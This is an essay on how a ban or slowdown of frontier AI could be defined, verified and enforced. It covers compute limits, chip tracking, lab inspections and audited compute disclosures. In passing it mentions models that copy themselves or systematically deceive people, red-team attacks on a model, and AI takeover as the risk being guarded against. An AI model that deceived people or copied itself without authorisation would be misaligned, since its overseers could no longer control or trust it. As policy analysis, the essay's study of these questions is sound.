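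TsviBT (2024), in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, asked which problems with a ban are really dealbreakers, using the difficulty of defining AGI as an example. Courts deal with fuzzy definitions all the time. Hernandez answers that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter. Companies would also exploit the vagueness, as multinationals do with tax law, and might avoid 80% of a ban while obeying its wording. The European Union's AI Act is little help as a model for an AGI ban because it prohibits selling and using certain systems but still lets companies build them internally, and its penalties are mainly fines.

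Nuclear agreements focus on precursors, the things someone needs before they can do harm. Inspectors look for quantities such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. Hernandez suggests that AI rules could similarly refer to a model's abilities, such as whether it can copy itself without help or systematically deceive people, though these are only illustrations. The analogy is imperfect because an inspector can weigh plutonium before anyone builds a bomb, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it has been at least partly trained.

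Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while only a few are needed to run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and developers make many copies during ordinary training. Nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone. A rule that inspectors can apply only to finished models may therefore come too late for prevention, which is the main reason people propose limits on compute.

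### How a compute limit wears away

Developers keep finding better algorithms and better data, so each year they need less compute to reach the same capability. Suppose a government bans training runs above 10^26 operations because it thinks a model trained with that much compute would be dangerous. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, then after two years a developer could legally train the same model with a ninth of the compute, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. To keep excluding that model, the government would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year.

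Smaller runs are also easier to hide. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second. The table shows what the same capability would need two years later at three rates of progress.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Time for the requirement to halve | Operations needed after two years | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
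| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10^24 | 320 |
| 60-fold | 2.0 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | 9 |

A threefold annual fall is near the bottom of the published range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects three similar estimates. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the requirement halves about every eight months, Amodei guessed that it falls fourfold each year, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated a threefold annual fall. Gundlach and colleagues studied the price of running models, so their result gives only rough support to the estimates for training. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026) estimated that the requirement falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more.

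The 60-fold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the least training compute that any model had used to reach each level of capability. Developers who are behind may progress faster than leaders because they can copy methods that already work. The figure also depends on the author's subjective weighting of the levels, so nine chips is best read as an extreme case.

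A limit may last longer than calculated. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2025 paper attributed most of the apparent progress to a handful of methods that help more as training runs get larger. In Forethought's hypothetical example, a method doubles efficiency in a tiny run but improves it a thousandfold in a run of 10^25 operations. Somebody with a small hidden cluster would miss most of that benefit. University of Chicago researchers found, in Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?*, that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. If that continues, a limit that also stopped large experiments would slow the progress that undermines it.

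Even so, the direction is clear. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a reason not to rely on nonproliferation, because governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep it working. Barnett draws the opposite conclusion, that governments would also have to restrict some AI research if they wanted to hold back progress for more than a few months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a version in which companies would stop research on frontier capabilities but could keep serving their existing models. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) suggest asking at what level of compute each policy stops working, which they call its enforcement breaking point.

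LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls this kind of difficulty governance misspecification, in which a rule's wording does not match its purpose. Ball would replace compute thresholds with rules for companies that spend heavily on research and development. That spending is tax-deductible, so companies already record it carefully and have a reason to overstate it. Such rules would keep the largest developers covered as their methods improve, but would do little about a secret government project because it would not file tax returns.

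### Starting, stopping and deciding in time

A company that promises to pause dangerous work commits itself to little if it also decides what counts as dangerous, because executives who want to launch a product can always decide that a pause isn't necessary yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found this weakness in a framework that promised to "pause development when necessary" without specifying what would trigger the pause.

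Choosing a better trigger is hard because, as Barnett admits, there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do. Barnett therefore advises governments to act early. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes right, but want a stronger justification for restrictions based on undemonstrated harms. This disagreement matters a lot for a ban on large training runs, but hardly at all for modest measures that both sides support, such as incident reporting.

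Few people have worked on the exit condition. Finke looked at eight cases, from nuclear arms control to the ozone agreements, and found that none had specific criteria for ending the treaty entirely. The treaties mostly regulate how a country may leave before the goal is met. An AI agreement also needs criteria for ending, because most people who propose one eventually want the benefits of advanced AI.

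Finke judges possible exit conditions partly by accuracy (whether they track the real danger) and verifiability (whether everyone can tell that the parties have met them). A fixed date is perfectly verifiable but inaccurate, because it arrives whether or not anybody has learned to control AI. Developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the wait preparing for a burst of work. A period without AI incidents is also easy to check, but somebody who wants the restriction to continue could stage an incident. A good record with restricted systems is also weak evidence about unrestricted ones.

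Progress in safety research would be a more accurate condition for ending the restrictions, but it is harder to establish. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours in total, and none of them got harmful output in all ten test cases. When an open challenge let more people try, several succeeded within five days. An agreement set to end when a system passed the first test would have ended too soon. Finke recommends imposing the restrictions with a five-year limit while a new organisation works out better conditions. This postpones the hardest decision, but it avoids both an arbitrary end and a restriction that nobody can lift.

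Officials also have to decide quickly. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, a threshold that takes two years to amend will be nine times too loose by then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by models that reason at length before they answer. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, which is less time than many legislatures need to pass a law. A limit that falls automatically each year could meet this criterion, as could an agency that can adjust the limit within bounds set by legislators.

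### Orders, checks and reasons to comply

In 2026 OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, but under protest. *The Law of Stop* (2026) uses the case to examine who could have ordered the delay. Executive Order 14,409, recently signed by the president, recognised the risks of frontier AI but did not specify who may halt a deployed system, and it expressly declined to authorise compulsory approval before release. A company that complies with a request under protest may refuse the next one, when a delay might hurt it more.

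An order is also of little use if nobody can tell whether a developer obeyed it. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an agreement's controls must cover any place with enough capacity to break it. This is a good test of coverage. An agreement that monitors every commercial data centre but exempts military ones fails it, however well it monitors the commercial ones.

Incentives are harder to design, because whoever is winning gives up the most by holding back. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that treaties, compute controls and monitoring of electricity use would all leave incentive or enforcement problems unsolved, since each depends on the cooperation of countries that might gain by defecting. Countries outside the agreement also need a reason to join, such as trade restrictions like the Montreal Protocol's. Barnett suggests that leaders worried enough to restrain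 their own AI companies would also be worried enough to enforce the rules abroad. That may be true of the leaders who sign, but it is less likely to be true of their successors, or of a government that signed under pressure without believing in the danger.

### Does delay bring any extra care?

A mechanism could meet every requirement discussed so far and slow AI by five years. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that such a delay would achieve nothing by itself. He writes that people who want a slowdown assume slower work is more careful work but cannot explain why. He allows one exception, Yudkowsky's plan to wait for breakthroughs in enhancing human intelligence. He thinks American institutions have been getting worse, so a delay of five or ten years would leave a less competent government in charge at the critical moment.

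He also expects warnings to backfire. He argues that officials who become convinced that AI will decide humanity's future will develop it for the military rather than regulate it to a halt. The US government, he says, has done this with every powerful new technology for a hundred years. He adds that people worried about superintelligence helped inspire and fund DeepMind and OpenAI.

People have explained how delay could help, so the claim that nobody can is too strong. According to a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a dangerous technology will probably cause smaller accidents first, and slower development leaves more time to respond to each one and correct the methods of control. The benefit is more definite in computer security, where Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose most restrictions, accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. The biologists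 who paused some genetic experiments in 1974 used the time to agree on containment rules at Asilomar.

In each of these cases, somebody did or could do particular work during the delay, but Landau-Taylor is right that nothing guarantees such work will happen. A company might move its safety researchers to other projects or use the pause to stockpile chips. The value of a delay depends on what improves and what gets worse during it. Two more years could be enough if researchers need three years to develop a reliable test for deception and have only one. But the same delay might achieve little if they don't know what experiment to try next, or need more capable models to try it on.

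His argument about declining institutions is less convincing. He offers no measure of the decline, and he admits that institutions also recover. The argument also relies on his claim that there was no good reason to expect AGI soon, which was easier to defend in January 2025 than after the acceleration that Epoch AI measured. If the critical moment may be only a few years away, improving universities and the civil service will probably take too long, and a delay might give those reforms time to work.

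The prediction about the military deserves more weight, although history is less uniform than he claims. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 and later joined the treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union also joined but secretly broke the treaty, as Boris Yeltsin later admitted. A government can decline to pursue a powerful technology, but its rivals may not do the same. A plan for the time gained has to cover military projects as well as the companies, and specify who will do the safety work, who will pay for it, and what result would count as success.

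### Where the criteria conflict

A mechanism strong enough to stop the largest companies, or a national government, could also do harm. Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government through emergency powers or executive orders. They ask anyone who proposes such measures to say where they would stop, such as whether they would ban open-weight models or prevent researchers from moving abroad. If proponents don't answer, Kapoor and Narayanan think it reasonable to expect their demands to grow as AI becomes more capable.

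Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, recommends two safeguards for AI laws in general: collecting data on whether a measure works, and adding a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless legislators renew it. He also endorses Amodei's advice to impose the least burden necessary.

These limits conflict with verification. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, inspectors have to monitor smaller clusters, so they may begin with a few enormous data centres and end up monitoring universities and small businesses. Barnett's restrictions on research could involve tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Such surveillance might be necessary to prevent a superintelligence, but it would give any government an alarming power, and it would grow more intrusive as the technology improved.

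Speed conflicts with accountability. An official who can halt a model within hours can also halt it by mistake, or to help a competitor, before a court has heard the developer. Legislators could allow a short emergency order and require a judge to approve any extension. This would protect developers better, but it would not suit a danger that takes months to investigate.

The choice of threshold also involves a trade-off between how well it tracks the danger and how easily inspectors can check it. Capability tests are more relevant than compute but easier to dispute. A mechanism can use a compute limit to decide which projects receive close attention and capability tests to decide what those projects may do next, though the tests may still come too late for strict prevention.

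Easy exit makes countries more willing to join an agreement but less able to rely on it. Finke would let countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, mainly in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, and would drop the clause if there were no such country. A country deciding whether to stop its own companies has to consider that its rival could be free to restart in four months.

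Sunset clauses raise the same difficulty inside a country, because people disagree about what should happen if the evidence is inconclusive when a restriction is due to expire. Someone who wants prevention would keep the restriction in force until there is evidence that building a superintelligence is safe, and would not want a deadlocked legislature to end it by accident. Ball or Frazier would want it to end unless legislators find evidence that it is still needed.

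## How could a slowdown be checked and cheating made unprofitable?

Like Coxon, the employees who signed Pacing the Frontier blamed rivalry for keeping laboratories in the race. They thought "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can explain why two companies might race even though both would prefer that neither did.

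### Two companies and a truce

In an invented example, companies A and B each decide whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 points by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets nothing by holding back and 1 point by racing. So A does better by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 1 point each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. Promising each other to hold back doesn't solve the problem, because each company would still gain a point by breaking its promise.

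The dilemma depends on the 4 assigned to racing while the rival holds back, which assumes that a company prefers this outcome to any other. Someone who thinks a hastily built superintelligence would endanger everyone, including its builder, would give that outcome a lower number, such as 2.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

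With these numbers, A prefers to do whatever B does, whether that is holding back or racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability q. Holding back is worth 3q to A on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so holding back is better when q is above 50%. Each company needs good evidence of what the other is doing, but neither has to threaten the other.

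AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) in effect argues that the United States and China are in an assurance game, where each prefers to slow down if the other does. Mass unemployment, terrorists with new weapons and rogue AI agents would hurt both countries, whichever one built the systems, and spies would probably steal any breakthrough before it gave either side a lasting lead. The argument is persuasive about loss of control, because neither country would benefit from it. It is weaker about military power, and it fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger. Designers of an agreement can't be sure what every party believes, so they should plan for a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

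Companies also face this choice repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company that breaks a truce gains 1 point immediately but loses 2 points in every later round, because its rival starts racing too. If each round has a probability d of being followed by another, the expected later loss is 2d/(1 − d), which is more than 1 point when d is above a third. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, suggests that risk assessments everybody trusts could create such a repeated game and let rivals slow down step by step. The group calls this very fragile, because one defector could send everyone back to racing. The truce also requires that companies find out quickly what their rivals are doing and that another round follows, which may not happen if somebody builds a superintelligence in this one.

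### When cheating stops paying

If some of the parties would rather win alone, an agreement has to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose a company gains g by cheating when nobody detects it. Inspectors detect the cheating with probability p, and the company then forfeits the gain and loses L through fines, a lost licence or retaliation. Cheating pays on average when

(1 − p)g > pL.

Adding pg to both sides gives g > p(g + L), so cheating is unprofitable when p exceeds g/(g + L). If g is 10 and L is 30, the break-even probability is 10/40, or 25%. Inspectors could miss almost three violations in four and still deter a company that reasons this way. The table shows how the break-even probability changes with the situation.

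| Situation | Gain g | Penalty L | Detection rate at which cheating breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| The prize is ten times as large | 100 | 30 | 77% |
| Inspectors are late, and the cheater keeps half the gain | 10 | 30 | 29% |
| Inspectors wrongly accuse 5% of honest companies | 10 | 30 | 29% |
| The cheater keeps the whole gain and is too strong to punish fully | 10 | 5 | None |

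The prize for winning an AI race could be enormous. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI. A badly designed slowdown could make the prize even larger. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns of a "software overhang", in which companies delay only their large training runs and keep improving their algorithms, so whoever trains first gets all the accumulated improvements at once. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes a similar point about chips. If countries keep building data centres during a pause and the agreement then collapses, the new race would be much faster than the one they stopped.

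Late detection is worse than the table's 29% suggests, because a company or country with a decisive lead in AI might be able to resist the penalty. If a caught cheater keeps a fraction k of the gain, the break-even chance of detection is g/(L + (1 − k)g). This rises only to 33% when the cheater keeps everything, provided the penalty L is still 30. But if L falls below the gain the cheater keeps, even certain detection doesn't deter. Inspectors therefore have to catch a violation while the violator is still weak enough to punish.

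Violations that last longer can also be easier to catch. If inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing a violation in any month, and the months are independent, they have a 27% chance of catching one that lasts three months and a 47% chance of catching one that lasts six. A long training run is therefore riskier to hide than a short one. Improvements in algorithms weaken deterrence too, because they make runs smaller and shorter.

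False alarms reduce the reward for honesty. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant company with probability f, it loses fL on average, and the break-even rises to (g + fL)/(g + L). A bigger problem is that most alarms can be false when few companies cheat. Suppose inspectors check 100 companies, two of which are cheating, and they catch half of the cheats and wrongly accuse 5% of the rest. They will raise about six alarms, and five of them will be false. A sensible agreement would therefore investigate each alarm before punishing anyone. It would also need a rule about companies or countries that refuse to be investigated. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, suggest presuming that a party that won't cooperate has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

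### Why inspectors would count chips

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that governments may refuse to sign an agreement if they can't tell whether others are complying, so the rule has to cover something that outsiders can observe. Compute is easier to monitor and restrict than algorithms, which are ideas, or data and model weights, which anyone can copy in hours. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three useful properties of compute: training runs need buildings that draw a lot of power, sellers can refuse to supply advanced chips, and anyone with access can count the operations a chip performs. A United Nations brief (2025) adds that only a few companies have the necessary computing power.

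Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An inspector counting new AI chips would therefore have only a handful of factories to visit.

Existing rules make little use of this. According to Ansari, the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, and none has an independent technical way to check how much compute a developer used. The figures can also be ambiguous. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that unclear accounting rules create loopholes in laws that apply above a certain amount of compute, and that careless rules could discourage companies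 from using compute to reduce risk.

Lifland says inspectors have to check both that the compute they can see is being used as its owner claims and that the owner has no other compute. He argues that nearly every proposal for pacing needs both checks, including proposals that don't mention compute. For example, a rule barring companies from using their newest model for AI research for nine months would achieve little if a company could run that model in a data centre nobody was watching.

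### Finding the chips

Chip accounting means keeping a register of AI chips from the factory to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would work for new chips, because an agreement could halt production in the worst case. Chips already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller and unknown owners. It could place only 15% of the total in specific buildings, though it had looked only for large sites.

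Satellites can help find the largest data centres, mainly by spotting cooling equipment. They reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. They should spot a site big enough for a training run on 32,000 chips. Two years later, better algorithms might let 3,600 chips do the same work, and satellites could miss a site that small. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail, while tracking new chips and supervising known data centres are much more robust. Their analysis covers only specialised AI chips and leaves out legal and political obstacles.

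Once inspectors know where chips should be, they can check that the chips are still there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspection, including live walkthroughs directed by an auditor, as relatively established and moderately effective. Export officials could use it now to look for smuggled chips, and the experience would help if governments later signed an agreement on AI.

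In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators that ending production of the chips would be the most robust way to stop the development of more powerful systems, and that technical verification would be more complicated and less reliable. Krueger is right that a closed factory is easy to check. But closing factories would do nothing about the 20 million chips already in use, and it would deny new chips to every hospital and business that wanted them for something harmless.

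### People inside the laboratories

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. The simplest way to find out is to send inspectors. AI Frontiers proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around the offices and data centres, question employees, and have read-only access to internal messages, experiment logs and code. AI companies already keep detailed records of the computing jobs they run, and many record employees' screens. Inspectors could use AI systems to search those records for anything suspicious.

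With that much access, they could enforce detailed rules. They could look into the jobs that use the most compute, limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or compare a model's abilities before and after refinement. AI Frontiers compares this to the decades when American and Russian inspectors entered each other's military bases and counted warheads.

The main advantage of inspections is that they need no new technology, but inspectors would see a rival country's most valuable commercial secrets. AI Frontiers answers that spies can steal those secrets anyway, which may be true but is unlikely to satisfy a company's shareholders. The claim that inspectors would easily notice forbidden training runs is untested. Companies keep accurate logs today because their own engineers rely on them, but a company that wanted to break a rule would have a reason to keep less accurate ones.

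Baker and colleagues recommend three methods that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Governments have long experience of all three and could start soon. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. A secret is harder to keep among 500 engineers than among five, and AI companies are steadily handing engineers' work to AI systems, so fewer people may know about future violations.

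### Instruments in the data centre

Inspectors could use instruments to see what chips are doing without getting access to everything else. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-based methods and rated how close each was to use. The most mature ones rely on information that companies already collect. Cloud providers, for example, track each customer's chip-hours for billing. Software that used such data to distinguish AI training from other work was right 95% of the time in one set of tests. However, nobody in those tests tried to disguise what they were doing, and researchers have not systematically measured how much the accuracy falls when somebody does.

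Electricity use shows roughly how hard a data centre is working, but not whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms. Without that figure, nobody can say whether an alarm is more likely to come from a violation or from legitimate work such as weather forecasting.

More precise instruments are still in development. A network tap copies the data passing between chips so that inspectors can later check it against what the company declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a tap that both sides of an agreement could trust. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, says the company is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips. The pilot combines network taps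 with recomputation, in which inspectors rerun part of a declared job and compare the results. A start-up called Lucid Computing is testing similar equipment against a government-funded team of attackers, who control the test plan and publish both failures and successes. Amodo is describing its own product, but a test like Lucid's could produce the evidence to settle whether these devices work.

Meters inside the chips could eventually count every operation. Drawing on earlier work, Ansari estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to install them in enough data centres. Even on the faster schedule, a country that started today would not have enough of them in place until about mid-2032. Ansari concludes that the methods an international treaty would need most are the least mature.

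| Method | What it could reveal | Maturity | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of new chips | Where new chips go | Feasible with existing technology | Misses chips already sold |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | In use | Unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
| Remote video inspection | Whether chips are where they should be | Relatively established | Doesn't show what the chips are doing |
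| Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers | What staff are working on | Nearly ready | Effectiveness is unknown |
| Billing records | Who used how many chip-hours | Ready | Covers one provider at a time |
| Power monitoring | How hard a site is working | Ready for rough checks | Can't identify AI training alone |
| Network taps and recomputation | Whether a declared job is the real one | Designs and small pilots | No proof at full scale |
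| Meters inside chips | How much computing a chip has done | Years of development | No working prototypes |

None of these methods has to be perfect, because the aim is to push the total chance of detection above the break-even point. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. If each caught only 5% of violations, together they would catch about 26%, just enough in the starting case above. But as with Ball's layers of defence, the failures may not be independent, since a government that can silence whistleblowers can probably also coach the people whom inspectors interview. Ansari argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof either, as long as tampering leaves traces, which is the standard that nuclear inspectors use.

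Governments that wanted an agreement this month would have to use blunter methods. MIRI's draft agreement would require owners to switch chips off wherever inspectors can't be sure what the chips are doing. David (in Somerville) (2026), who surveys the research in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* but disclaims expertise, thinks a treaty to pause training would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better verification tools would let their owners turn them back on. That would make an agreement much easier to accept, but it may not make governments want one. Even *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an appeal for more people to work on these tools, says the possibility of verification is unlikely to be decisive by itself.

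### A worked proposal for American companies

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project in November, gives the most detailed plan for verifying a slowdown in the near term. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute, an independent auditor would check the disclosures, and the companies would then move compute away from research that makes AI more capable.

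A company would begin by logging every job that runs on its chips, including how many chip-hours it used, on what kind of chip, when, and for whom. For research jobs, the company would also need to attach the code and data, and link to any AI agent that had started the job. For customers' jobs, it would record which model answered and whether the exchange was later used for training.

Then the company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. Work counts as capabilities research if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. This covers experiments with new algorithms, the preparation of training data, training itself, and the coding agents that help with any of these. Larsen and Dean admit they have no precise definition. An experiment that trains a model to detect its own mistakes might make it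 both safer and better at programming. Under their rule, it would count as capabilities research, which closes a loophole but could discourage some useful safety work.

Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, its methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancy the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects it hasn't classified as capabilities research, chosen at random, with projects that use more compute more likely to be picked. If mislabelled capabilities research takes up 10% of the compute outside the capabilities category, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including some of it. At 1%, the chance is about 26%. A sample this small would therefore probably expose a large misstatement, but only if the descriptions are honest and readers can recognise capabilities research from them.

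For this reason, Larsen and Dean want misreporting punished. Companies could start by putting the disclosures in the safety documents that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial reports or another channel with real liability. Executives who might be liable for a false figure would have good reason to check it themselves.

Auditors could still be deceived. Executives might lie, or staff might mislead the executives. A company could also drift into misreporting without lying outright, by resolving every doubtful case in its own favour or relying on work that other companies do with their own compute. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) say that the basic version of their method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to get around the rules.

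That figure is an estimate based on argument, for an audit that nobody has carried out. Its importance also depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If a company reports that it uses 15% of its compute for capabilities research and the error is 6% of that number, the true share is below 16%. If the error is six percentage points of all the company's compute, the true share could be 21%, and the company would be doing 40% more of this research than it admits.

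### What the shift would look like, and how much time it might buy

Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with an invented company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customers' work that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
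| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities research loses 70% of its compute. Most of that compute goes to customers, which should make the plan easier for the company to accept, since it can charge them for it. Compute for research that doesn't advance capabilities, including safety research, almost triples.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a somewhat stricter limit, capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027, would postpone an intelligence explosion by a year. The start date is an important assumption because a later start would leave less research to slow down. January 2027 is only weeks away, and no company is yet subject to such a cap.

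A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. If a company's total compute grew at that rate and it had to cut capabilities research from 64% to 15% of the total, it would need about 2.1 doublings, or just under 13 months, to bring the compute for this research back to its level before the cut. If progress depended only on compute, every advance would arrive about a year late. The agreement may be partly luck, because the calculation ignores better ideas and AI systems that do research themselves, either of which could lengthen or shorten the delay.

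A fixed percentage cap limits the share of a company's compute that goes to research but not the total, so research starts growing again as soon as the company buys more chips. A limit on the growth of compute would have a more lasting effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Regulators would have to keep lowering a percentage cap to get the same effect.

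Progress could also come from work in the other categories. When the AI Futures Project modelled an earlier version of the plan in August, it let companies use 5% of their compute for capabilities research and assumed that safety research would accidentally contribute as much again, doubling the effective allowance. That version dealt with mislabelled work differently, by requiring companies to use a minimum share of compute for safety research and publish nearly all of the code and results. A company that hid capabilities research in this share would therefore help its competitors. Auditors would have less to classify, but companies might keep their best methods out of the safety work to avoid revealing them, which would make that work less useful.

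### Doubts about the plan

Larsen and Dean published quickly because they think the situation is urgent, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail". They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that year to set up something more durable, such as the international agreements known as Plan A and Plan S. Lifland, who works with them, says he has medium confidence in the case for verified disclosures.

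The economist Li Gan (2026) questions whether capabilities research is the best source of compute for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a laboratory that can take this compute from either capabilities research or customers. If AI development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces the risk to 51%. A starting risk of 25% falls to 14%. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. In this model, nearly all the reduction in risk comes from extra safety research, whereas Larsen and Dean would give most of the freed compute to customers.

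Two of Gan's assumptions limit what we can conclude from this. First, the hypothetical regulator is not allowed to delay any new capability beyond a set deadline, so the model excludes the long slowdowns that others hope for. Second, Gan assumes that more compute reliably produces more knowledge about safety. If researchers are short of ideas or of time to think, extra chips will help less than the model predicts, and extra months may help more.

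IFP, the think tank that published policy ideas on automated research, accepts the idea of pacing but not an immediate cap. It would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, then have companies move resources out of that work only if it crossed a threshold. This avoids giving up benefits for a danger that may not appear, but somebody has to choose the threshold and notice in time that a company has crossed it. The verified logs would help people notice, so companies could build them now even if they disagree about the cap.

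Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try some form of pacing soon, but complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice and that many of the available mechanisms are flawed. He worries that policymakers will rush into a bad version if nobody has prepared a better one. Larsen and Dean's plan is at least specific enough to test. A company could run the plan's logging and classification for a few months without slowing anything down, let an outside team try to fool the auditors, and publish the error rate.

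## Do the companies' and lawmakers' plans meet the need?

An audit like Larsen and Dean's will happen only if a company volunteers for it or somebody with authority orders it. By December 2026, companies and lawmakers had put forward plans ranging from a nonbinding petition to state laws with fines.

### A request for tools

The employees who signed Pacing the Frontier in July 2026 made no binding commitments. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request that the US government back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast companies automate AI research. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 names on the first day, including staff at smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines. Amodei also signed, so the request had some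 support from management.

Nolan reported that the signatories want tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. It is reasonable to want such tools even if they may never be needed. But the signatories did not supply any, and their request does not specify what would make a slowdown necessary, so a government could grant it in full and never slow development.

Some signatories also want a milder slowdown than many readers would assume. Ball, who signed, explains that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). On this reading, pacing would limit future acceleration without reducing the present speed. Leicht warns that as long as nobody knows what pacing would mean, opponents will accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters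 will promise benefits that never arrive.

On 4 August Josh Gottheimer, a congressman from New Jersey, endorsed the letter and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which was more than the signatories had requested.

### What Amodei asked for in June and September

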